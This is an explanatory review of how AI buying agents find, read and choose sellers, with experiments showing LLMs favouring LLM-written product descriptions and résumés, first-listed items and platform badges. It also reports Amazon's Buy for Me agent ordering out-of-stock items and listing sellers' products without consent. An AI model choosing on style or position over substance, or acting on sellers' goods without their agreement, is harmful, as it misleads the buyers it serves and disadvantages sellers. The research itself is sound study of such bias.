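# Do AI buying agents favour sellers that machines can read easily?

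## How a buying agent finds, reads and chooses a seller

A buying agent is an AI system that searches, compares or purchases on behalf of a person or firm. Today's buying agents run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that read instructions and produce text or actions. If someone asks for running shoes under $80, the agent looks up products, reads what sellers have published about them, and returns a shortlist or places an order. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, call it "assistance" when the agent draws up a shortlist and the person chooses, and "delegation" when the agent picks the product itself, subject to the person's approval. Companies now offer both kinds of agent to the public. Amazon's Shop Direct shows customers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and an Amazon agent called Buy for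 Me can order tens of millions of those products for them.

A seller's chance of winning an order from a buying agent depends partly on how machine-legible the seller is, meaning how well software can reach, read and act on its offers, terms and ordering steps without guessing. Suppose there are two equally good florists, one who publishes prices, stock and delivery charges online and one who quotes over the phone. If agents send nearly all their orders to the florist with the website, they may be favouring that kind of seller, or they may never have learned what the other florist charges. Telling these explanations apart requires following a purchase from the instruction to the order.

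### From instruction to order

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a test of merchants' websites, gives a typical instruction for a buying agent. The agent must find one adult a return flight on fixed dates for $200 or less in total, including a carry-on bag, with a full refund if the traveller cancels within 24 hours. It has to check the flight, the budget and the refund condition against what the airline has published. It also needs authority to spend. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard from Google for payments by agents, the buyer can review the finished basket and approve it. Alternatively, the buyer can sign constraints in advance and let the agent complete a purchase that fits them, without anyone having to see the basket before the agent pays.

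The agent then searches for candidates. The sellers it finds and reads form its consideration set, the economists' term for the options a chooser looks at before deciding. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, modelled human choosers this way. In their model, each option enters the set with its own fixed probability, independently of the others, and the chooser takes the best option in the set. If the set is empty, the chooser takes nothing.

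Agents select products for the set in different ways. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists data from merchants and other providers, such as price and description, along with answers the model generates before it considers new search results. Products that appeared in the model's training data may therefore have an advantage. The set can also be very small. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where buyers' agents deal with businesses' agents, most models contacted only a small subset of the available businesses, even when the search returned more.

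Next the agent has to reach the offer, and many sites run software that challenges or refuses automated visitors. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two kinds of automated visitor, both openly identified as such, to the home pages of 555 merchants. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither could read the page. Some of those failures were timeouts or connection errors, and the visitors carried no signature that a site could verify, so a well-known company's agent might fare better. The researchers work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial partner that runs a shopping agent, so they have some stake in the subject. Merchants can also choose to let agents in, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT shopping research* points those who want to be sure of appearing in its results to a procedure for admitting its agent.

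### What the agent actually sees

Agents can receive the same offer in different forms. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the agent gets a screenshot of the shop page. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the agent gets a trimmed version of the code for the part of the page visible in the browser window, and it has to scroll for the rest. Because this second agent gets no images, it cannot see a price that appears only inside one.

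Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four mock shops to compare several more routes. One agent clicks through ordinary pages, reading the outline of headings, buttons and text that browsers also provide to screen readers. Another searches an index of text that a crawler collected earlier, so it never visits the shop. A third calls functions such as "search" or "add to cart" that the shop exposes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. The fourth sends plain-language questions to an NLWeb endpoint, a service on the shop's side that returns records in a shared vocabulary.

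These routes differ in what they require of the seller. Reading ordinary pages requires no extra work from the seller, and an index needs only a site that the crawler can access. MCP and NLWeb require the shop, or somebody acting for it, to build and run an interface. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the buying agent receives offers as messages from a business's own agent instead of reading pages.

Much of this depends on structured data, meaning facts such as price and stock published in labelled fields that software can read directly. For example, under OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, a merchant sends one row per item with nine basic fields: an identifier, title, description, link, brand, seller's name, image, availability and price. Two more fields give the seller's country and the countries it sells to. The system rejects a row if the availability field is empty or contains a word it doesn't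 recognise, but a merchant who doesn't know the stock level may enter "unknown". A blank shipping price means that the price is unknown, not that shipping is free.

A labelled field may not give an agent enough information to make a decision. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues give the example of "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply". Software can read this, but it doesn't settle whether a particular buyer could return a particular item. Similarly, a shipping charge in OpenAI's feed is not a quote for the total at checkout, and OpenAI tells shoppers to confirm the final price, including taxes and fees, with the merchant. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) want not only readable data but also buttons and forms that an agent can identify and operate, and evidence, including dates, that the information is reliable and current.

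### Choosing, and then getting the order through

The agent then compares the offers it has found. When more than one merchant sells the same product, OpenAI ranks them on factors like availability, price, quality and whether each is the maker or primary seller. An agent that works from a screenshot may read the page, compare the offers and choose one in a single step.

The agent's last step is to place the order. UCP's *Checkout Capability* describes how this works under the Universal Commerce Protocol, another Google-backed standard, which covers dealings between agents and merchants. The agent opens a checkout session and supplies the buyer's details, and the merchant's system reports what is missing. Once nothing is missing, the agent can complete the order. The standard has error codes for an item out of stock, an address the merchant can't deliver to and a failed payment. It also has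 a status for when the merchant needs something its interface can't collect, in which case the agent must give the buyer a link to finish on the merchant's own site. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* offers the same steps as a few functions that agents can call, and when a checkout needs the buyer, the agent passes it over in the same way.

Amazon's agent, Buy for Me, has already ordered products that a seller couldn't supply. In Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026), Angie Chua, founder of the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, describes a run of orders from the agent, many of them for products that she had stopped selling or that were out of stock.

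### Three ways to lose a sale

When two sellers offer the same good at the same price and on the same terms, one can still lose the sale in three ways. The agent may never reach its offer or may be unable to read it. The agent may read both offers and prefer the other seller's wording or name. Or the agent may choose its offer, but the order then fails. These categories overlap a little. Elnaffar and Rashidi describe agents that understand a page correctly and then press the wrong button, which might spoil either a search or a checkout.

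Only some of this is bias, if bias means that the agent's choice shifts with something that makes no difference to the buyer. An agent that leans towards an LLM-written description over a human-written one with the same facts is clearly biased. This tendency is called AI–AI bias when it is stronger in agents than in people. A preference for a familiar name is harder to judge, because a name can carry real information about reliability, but it is also bias when quality and terms are already equal. *Magentic Marketplace* and the mock shops can test for such effects because their designers control what each seller offers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tests directly for hidden preferences between sources, and its Amazon results suggest that agents are not necessarily worse than what they replace. When choosing among Amazon sellers, models gave more weight to ratings and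 price even without guidance, whereas Amazon's own Buy Box algorithm heavily favoured items that Amazon sells or ships.

Avoiding sellers with unclear terms is a different matter. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe an agent trying to book a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but doesn't mention tax. An agent that books anyway risks overspending its owner's money, so a careful human assistant would move on to a hotel that gives a full price, even if the resort would have turned out cheaper. The case for moving on is weaker when the agent could easily ask the resort for the total, because by not asking it might miss a better price.

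Order failures can justify caution in the same way, but a rule that rewards easy ordering may also serve the platform. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) quotes OpenAI's ranking factors for merchants at the time, which included whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, OpenAI's tool for paying inside the chat. A buyer might well value a one-step purchase. OpenAI also collected a fee on these purchases, though it said the fee didn't affect results. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the company was letting merchants use their own checkouts instead, and by October 2026 its published ranking factors no longer mentioned Instant Checkout.

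### How far legibility alone can go

An invented example shows how much of a gap can open up with no preference at all. Sellers A and B offer the same good on the same terms. The agent reaches A with probability 0.95 and, having reached it, manages to read the offer with probability 0.90, so it ends up having read A with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. For B the figures are 0.80 and 0.50, which gives 0.40. The two events are independent. If the agent has read both offers it picks at random, and if it has read only one it takes that one. (Random choice between equals is an addition to Manzini and Mariotti's model, where the chooser always has a strict ranking.)

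| Offers the agent has read | Probability | Sales to A | Sales to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.855 × 0.40 = 0.342 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Only A | 0.855 × 0.60 = 0.513 | 0.513 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.145 × 0.40 = 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Neither | 0.145 × 0.60 = 0.087 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.684 | 0.229 |

About 68% of attempts end in a purchase from A, 23% in a purchase from B, and 9% without a purchase. A gets about three times as many purchases as B, even though the agent has no preference between them.

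Now suppose the agent prefers B and takes it every time it has read both offers. B's share rises to 40%, but A still sells more, at 51%, because in more than half of all attempts A is the only offer the agent has read. Someone looking only at sales figures would conclude that the agent prefers A, when it really prefers B. To measure preference, a researcher has to show the agent both offers, or at least know which ones it read.

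The remedy differs too. If B's page becomes as easy to read as A's, so that its chance of being read rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and the agent is again indifferent, B's share goes from 23% to 41% with no change to the agent. Retraining the agent to ignore writing style would not help B here. The numbers are made up, and treating failures as independent is a simplification. Real failures may cluster, for instance when an agent's connection drops and it can't reach any seller.

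### Small, human-run and hard to read

Debate about buying agents often lumps together small sellers, sellers run by people and sellers that machines struggle to read. The UK Small Business Commissioner's *Agentic Commerce* warns that agents may recommend only one to three options and that small firms without rich product data risk exclusion. The warning is plausible, but it comes from a discussion among industry experts hosted by the payments company Stripe and includes no measurements.

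Larger sellers are not always easier for buying agents to read. Shopify, a hosted commerce platform, runs online shops for merchants and can publish their product data to agents. OpenAI already receives product data from Shopify merchants without their having to do anything, so a one-person shop on Shopify can be easier for ChatGPT to read than a much bigger firm with its own website. Three of the four large consumer brands that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined in detail blocked the researchers' self-declared automated visitors at the offer pages. Small sellers outside a hosted platform have fewer ways to get their product data to ChatGPT, since OpenAI's *Get Started* guide for merchants restricts direct product feeds to approved partners.

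Some small sellers are easier for machines to read than they would like. The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026) quotes a stationery seller who calls her business "a one-woman show" and had to ask Amazon to remove her products. She said she might not be able to manage a sudden hundred orders. Amazon replied that the programmes were tests, that they help businesses reach new customers and that sellers can opt out. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, was happy with the extra business until buyers began to complain about listings that Amazon's tool had generated.

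Whether people or software run a business is separate from how easily an agent can read it. A workshop where one person answers every email can publish complete prices and return terms, and a fully automated retailer might not show tax until the last step. Human involvement matters to an agent mainly when the terms don't exist until someone agrees them. In UCP's example, the buyer must select a delivery window, but the merchant's interface has no way to collect the answer. The agent then has to hand the checkout back to the buyer, and if the buyer isn't there, the seller may lose the order.

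## Paired-text experiments: do models prefer offers written by models?

To test whether wording sways a buying agent, researchers can show it two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by an LLM, and ask it to pick one. Access, price and terms can't explain the choice, because they are the same for both. The central experiment of this kind is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, PNAS, July 2025). Its design comes from research on hiring discrimination, in which Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Laurito and colleagues instead varied who wrote the text. They never told the models who had written each description, so any effect had to come from the writing.

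### Products, papers and films

The human texts were descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models wrote the competing texts: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, which anyone can download. The same five models then chose between the human and model texts, so each judged its own texts and those of the other four.

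To match the content of the product descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4 reduce each human description to a list of features, leaving out the sales language. A model then wrote a new description from the title and the list, without seeing the original. *AI AI Bias*, a 2024 preprint by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, gives the prompt, which includes the instruction "Make it attractive to buyers". For the papers, a model read everything except the abstract and wrote a new abstract of roughly the same length as the original. (Without the length limit, the models' abstracts were two to three times as long.) For the films, a model wrote a summary from memory, given only the title and year. The two summaries of a film may therefore differ in plot details as well as style, so the film pairs are the most loosely matched of the three sets.

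The researchers showed the choosing model each pair twice, once in each order. For products, they asked the model what it would recommend to a client and told it to choose only one, even if the products were more or less identical. In the other prompts, they asked which paper belonged in a literature review and which film to recommend for purchase. They left out answers without a clear choice.

They also had 13 research assistants choose between the human-written texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six people judged each kind of item. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the LLM-written text.

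| Writer and item | Chosen by LLMs | Chosen by people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4, films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The effect is by far the largest for products, where people tended to prefer the human text and the models tended to prefer the LLM's. Against GPT-4's descriptions, a seller with a human-written description won about one in nine of the models' choices, compared with the half it would have won if the models had been indifferent to wording. The effect reversed slightly for GPT-3.5's film summaries, which people chose a little more often than the LLMs did.

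### Why the baseline is what people choose

An LLM's description may be better, in which case choosing it isn't bias. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which LLMs choose LLM-written text more often than people do. They argue that if the prose carried real evidence about the product, human readers should respond to it too, so the human rate is a plausible upper limit on the preference that such evidence could justify. By this measure, the models showed no bias towards GPT-3.5's film summaries, even though they chose them more than half the time.

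The argument holds only if LLMs aren't noticing something useful that people miss. The preprint says LLMs may be "superhuman" shoppers, but that bias is the more likely explanation. Bias is surely more likely for the product pairs, since both descriptions in a pair cover the same item and are based on the same facts.

A more awkward problem is that people have their own tastes. If the research assistants disliked advertising language, that would lower the human rate and widen the gap even if the models' choices stayed the same. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the models were 39 points above an even split and people were 14 points below it, which together make up the 53-point gap. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, people account for 21 of the 37 points, more than half of the gap.

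The human sample is also small, and the researchers call it preliminary. The rate at which humans preferred GPT-4's product descriptions rose from 28% in the preprint to 36% in the journal article. The product result holds despite that change, but a change of the same size would eliminate most of the film result.

The preprint counts the human assistants' "no preference" answers in the total but leaves out the models' unclear answers. Dropping the "no preference" answers would raise the human rate from 29% to 34% for GPT-3.5's product descriptions and from 46% to 53% for its abstracts. This hardly matters for the products, but it matters a good deal for the abstracts, where the published gap is only 11 points.

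### How a habit of picking first hides a preference

The models' own rates also need correcting, because some models tend to choose whichever text comes first. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% of cases it picks the LLM's text 90% of the time. Each text comes first in half of the trials, so the LLM's text gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of all choices from position alone and another 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 from the remaining cases. The total of 58% suggests only a slight preference, although the model picks the LLM's text 90% of the time when position doesn't decide the choice.

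If position settles a share *f* of the choices, and the model picks the LLM-written text at rate *p* in the rest, the observed rate is 0.5*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. Showing each pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring either author, but the bias still pulls the observed rate towards 50%. It can therefore make a real preference for LLM-written text look smaller, but it can't create one.

In some of the tests, the models strongly favoured whichever text came first. GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time, and Llama chose the first product description equally often. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the researchers' public files and found that position decided 40% of the pairs in the median run, among the 27 runs that recorded it. Position decided Llama's choice in 72% of the pairs containing its own product descriptions,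 compared with 26% of the pairs containing other models' descriptions. Llama therefore seemed to favour its own descriptions about 20 points less than other models'. When Żatuchin removed the pairs that position had decided, the difference almost disappeared.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, identify the same problem in tests of shopping agents: a habit of picking the first option can average out to 50% and look like indifference. They also show that similarly high choice rates can hide large differences in how much a sales claim is worth. They added short claims to one of two matched products and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six claims or framings each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. An 89% preference between identical products therefore matters to the seller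 who loses, but it doesn't show how much extra an agent would let its owner pay for AI-written prose, which Buecheler and colleagues did not measure.

### Style, quality or prejudice

In the PNAS letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questions whether the experiments show discrimination at all, since the models may respond to superficial regularities of style without recognising an AI author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, largely accept this description. They suggest a halo effect, in which the familiar AI style makes the product seem better. They still call this a defect in reasoning, because the style of a description is poor evidence about the product, and a seller who writes in another style loses the sale whether or not the model recognises an AI author.

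Yu also suspected that some of the human texts were amateur work and less polished than the models' versions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they don't report who wrote the descriptions they used. The texts may also have differed in length. The preprint's product prompts set no word limit, unlike its prompt for abstracts, and a longer description might have won partly because it contained more information.

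Yu's last objection was that LLMs learn to write effectively, so their preferences may reflect efficiency and not prejudice. But the research assistants preferred the human-written product descriptions, which suggests that the LLM versions were not more effective with human readers. If "effective" means effective with other LLMs, Kulveit and colleagues argue, the objection only restates the risk they set out to study. They agree with Yu that the human test should be repeated with larger and more varied groups of people.

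Laurito and colleagues also suggest that an apparent bias against people in general might partly be a bias against certain groups of people. Human writing can carry traces of the writer's class, nationality or dialect that LLM prose mostly lacks, and earlier research found that LLMs make prejudiced decisions based on dialect. They think both biases are probably at work but say their data can't separate them. Products showed the largest gap. If professionals wrote most of the product descriptions, we would expect few such traces in them, which counts somewhat against social bias as the main explanation. Only a test that measures or varies the traces could settle the question.

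### The résumé experiments

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a larger experiment of the same type with résumés to test for self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by people or other models. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs were widely used. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one, within a word range based on the human summaries. The same model was then shown only the original and new summaries, in random order, and chose the stronger.

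Xu and colleagues measure bias as the rate at which a model chooses its own summary minus the rate at which it chooses the human one. A model that picks its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human one in 9% has a bias of 82 percentage points. On this measure, eight of the nine models they tested favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 percentage points.

A model might choose its own summaries because they really are clearer. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted statistically for length, tone, sentence structure and closeness to the rest of the résumé. After the adjustment, the five larger models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%, which means that they chose their own summaries in roughly 84% to 91% of pairs. (Abstracts of the study give other ranges, including 68% to 88% and, in the conference version, 68% to 92%.) Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The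 three models in that comparison consistently chose their own summaries, even where the people thought the human-written summary was better.

In the main experiment, the model never saw the human summary, so the two summaries could mention different facts. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the model revised the human summary, improving its clarity and wording without changing the candidate's experience and qualifications. The bias shrank but persisted in most models, and in some it still exceeded 90%. This version is closer to a seller asking an LLM to polish an existing listing. It also makes missing facts a much less likely explanation for the bias, though a polished summary may still be better in ways that the statistical adjustment doesn't capture.

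To estimate how the bias could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human summary and once with a summary by the evaluating model. The model then chose four entries for interview. Averaged over three models, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in agriculture and the car trade.

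They tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to judge only the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé. The second was a majority vote among the evaluating model and two much smaller Llama models that showed little or no self-preference.

| Model | Bias before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
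| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it works unevenly. The vote is probably less useful than it looks, because much of the improvement could come from added noise. If the two small models simply flipped coins, they would disagree half the time and leave the decision to the large model. The other half of the time they would agree, and their random choice would decide the vote. That alone would halve the bias, taking GPT-4o from 82% to 41%. The noise would make the shortlist fairer between authors without improving the quality of the candidates on it. An agent that bought things by this method might sometimes ignore a real difference in quality.

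The résumé experiments show that models also favour LLM-written text in hiring, which resembles buying in some ways. These experiments had far more human writers and a limit on length. But the prompt asked for the summary that better presented skills and experience, so it partly invited the models to judge the writing, whereas the product prompt asked what to buy. An employer may also have good reason to care how an applicant writes, while a shopper learns little about running shoes from the prose in their listing. The summaries also had no equivalent of a price, a delivery date or customer reviews, any of which might outweigh wording in a purchase.

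### Why a model might prefer AI-written text

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. They rely on earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. The effect of the instruction to ignore authorship fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same instruction also told the models to concentrate on content. It could have worked by reducing the influence of style of any kind.

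If self-recognition were the main cause, each model should like its own writing more than the other models like it. Żatuchin tested this on the PNAS data. With five writers and five choosers, the results form a grid in which each cell gives the rate *y* at which chooser *j* picked writer *i*'s text over the human one:

*y*(*i*, *j*) = μ + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + γ·[*i* = *j*] + error

Here μ is the overall level, *a* is how readily the models as a group choose a given writer's text, and *b* is how readily a given chooser picks LLM-written text in general. γ applies only where a model judges its own text, and measures any extra preference for that text. In a complete grid, γ is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products that is 78.8% minus 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points. Over all three kinds of item it is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8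 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. The test would detect a true own-text preference of five points 97% of the time.

All five models in the PNAS study chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, at rates from 77% to 95%. A seller would therefore not have needed a different text for each buyer's model. This bears on what Laurito and colleagues call the "gate tax", the cost of AI writing help to people who need it to avoid being passed over. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business, but anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

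The "self-preference" in the résumé results was probably mostly a preference for LLM-written text in general. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it favoured DeepSeek-V3's by 39 points. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries over those of both other models, but with human judgements of quality as the benchmark, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

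Familiar wording could explain a shared taste. LLMs work by predicting text piece by piece, and perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of *N* pieces, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gave to piece *k* before seeing it. If the model gave every piece a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. According to Żatuchin's review of this research, Wataoka and colleagues found that LLM judges give higher scores to texts with low perplexity, whoever wrote them. Different LLMs learn from similar data and may find each other's prose unsurprising. On this account, a human seller who writes in a predictable way would do well too, and one with an unusual voice would do badly.

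The same preference may operate before an agent compares any offers. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts earlier findings that search systems that match texts by meaning favour LLM-written passages over human passages with the same meaning. One hypothesis is that these systems treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. This bias could remove a human-written offer from consideration before the agent reads it.

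A simpler explanation is that LLMs write promotional copy and also prefer it. All five models in an exploratory study in *Advertising to Agents* (2026) favoured promotional descriptions of software tools over neutral ones. Laurito and colleagues' preprint partly tests this explanation, because it also used a plainer prompt that asked for a product listing with no instruction to attract buyers. With that prompt, the average preference across the eight choosing models stayed at 83% for GPT-4's descriptions and fell by five or six points for GPT-3.5's. The instruction to attract buyers therefore explains little of the GPT-4 result, though GPT-4 may write promotional listings without being asked.

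### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the product experiment on 2026 models. The five models in the PNAS study all date from 2024 or earlier, and those in the résumé study are about as old. Newer studies test parts of the explanation, and they give no reason to assume the old rates still hold.

Models have become much better at recognising AI writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a given text. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. It therefore seems unlikely that the older models in the PNAS study preferred AI-written text because they recognised it as such. A current agent could easily recognise it, but Desai and colleagues did not test whether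 recognising AI text makes a model favour it more.

Telling a model that a text was written by AI might well make the model like it less. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between literary passages written by people and by AI. Without labels, they picked the AI passage 49.5% of the time, so the preference for AI text seen in product descriptions doesn't extend to all kinds of writing. The rate fell to 41.0% when a label truthfully credited the passage to "an award-winning AI", and rose to 60.6% when a label wrongly credited it to a human.

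Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a related effect in ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then scored its own selection and those of the other models. Because the wording on the list was the same for every model, no judge could recognise its own selection by writing style. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But when they labelled a selection as the judge's own, it scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they credited it to another language model, whether or not the label was true.

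Weak judging may also explain some of the older evidence for self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a model favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong answer from a similar model. If the two rates match, the cause is the difficulty of the question, not self-preference. Żatuchin reports that only about half of the previously reported cases passed this check. The check covers answers to questions, so it doesn't establish whether models share a preference for AI-written product descriptions.

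A new run of the product experiment could be small. Żatuchin calculates that a test of eight models, with 200 trials per pairing, would detect a five-point own-model premium about 86% of the time, and recommends adding models, several from each company, before adding trials. Recording the position of each chosen item would let researchers correct for any tendency to choose the first one. Raising the price of the AI-described product, as Buecheler and colleagues did with sales claims, would show how much the preference costs a buyer.

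## Mock-shop experiments: which listings and brands agents pick

A shop page gives an agent much more information than a pair of descriptions, including the prices, star ratings, review counts and badges of several rival products and the order in which they appear. Any of these might outweigh a preference for AI-written prose or introduce a bias of its own. Researchers have built mock shops in which they can change one detail at a time to measure how much each affects the agent's choice.

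### Eight products on a page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built ACES, a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They used real products sold on Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent received a screenshot and a request to buy something that would suit a typical person. The detailed results cover three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

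The researchers ran about 500 scenarios in each category. In every scenario they shuffled the products and randomly changed each one's price, rating and number of reviews. They also randomly assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a notice that only a few items were left. Because chance decided which product got the endorsement, its effect can't be due to better products being endorsed more often. The same is true of position, price, rating, number of reviews and the other two tags.

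They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of how people choose from a set of options. It gives each product *j* on the page an attractiveness *V*(*j*) and turns that into a selection share, the fraction of trials in which the agent picks the product:

*V*(*j*) = *a*(position) + Σ *t*(tag) + *p*·ln(price) + *r*·ln(reviews) + *s*·rating + θ(*j*)

share(*j*) = exp *V*(*j*) / Σ exp *V*(*k*), summed over all eight products *k*

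*a* is a bonus or penalty for the product's row and column, compared with the bottom right-hand corner. Each tag the product has adds its own weight *t*. The weights *p*, *r* and *s* measure how sensitive the agent is to price, reviews and rating. Price and reviews enter as logarithms, so a 10% price rise has the same effect on a $5 tube of toothpaste as on a $500 washing machine. The last term, θ, covers everything about the product that stayed the same throughout, such as its brand, title and picture. The full model also has a random term for influences the formula leaves out.

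For example, the endorsement has a weight of 1.06 for Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies a product's odds by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product that the agent picks 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The endorsement raises those odds to 0.321, so the agent picks the product 24% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, each starting from 10%.

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
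|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gets the "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 star | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price rises by 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

All three models favour products with lower prices, better ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. Their sensitivity to price is close to published estimates for people choosing between brands. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favour the top row so strongly that a seller who moved up to it could roughly double the price and keep the same share. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, that seller could raise the price by only 17%.

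The best spot on the page also depends on the model. If position had no effect, each of eight identical products would get 12.5% of the sales. The fitted formula gives the top left-hand corner 37% with GPT-4.1, which is the highest share for that model. The best spot is second in the top row with Claude Sonnet 4 (27%) and third with Gemini 2.5 Flash (20%). The worst spots get between 3% and 6%. A shop that arranges its page for human shoppers may therefore favour different sellers depending on which model the buying agent uses.

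The penalty for the "Sponsored" tag matters to new sellers, who often have to pay to be seen. An advertisement can still be worth buying if it moves the product to a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top raises a product's chance of being picked far more than the tag lowers it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag cancels most of the gain. The endorsement, which only the platform can award, has a much larger effect than the tag.

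In a different mock shop, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages, and found large, predictable shifts in what agents chose.

### A clean list is not a neutral list

An agent that works from a screenshot might misread the page, which could explain some of the position effects. Allouah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a structured list instead of a page. The list gave each product's title, price, rating, review count and tags in labelled fields, much as a merchant's data feed might. The position effects persisted. The table shows the share that the fitted formula gives to several list positions when all eight products are identical.

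| Place in the list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Third | 16% | 13% | 22% |
| Fourth | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Last | 4% | 9% | 11% |

The Gemini column is the least certain, because the researchers ran only 100 trials per category for it and only the third position clearly differed from the last. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the first product in the list more than seven times as often as the last. The tags also mattered more in the list than on the page for two of the models. A "Sponsored" label cut a 10% share to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 2% with GPT-4.1, while the endorsement raised the same share to more than half with all three models.

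So a seller with perfect structured data can still lose to an equal rival because of the order in which somebody else's system lists them. Good data gets the seller onto the list, but whoever sorts the list and awards the badges still has much power over the sale.

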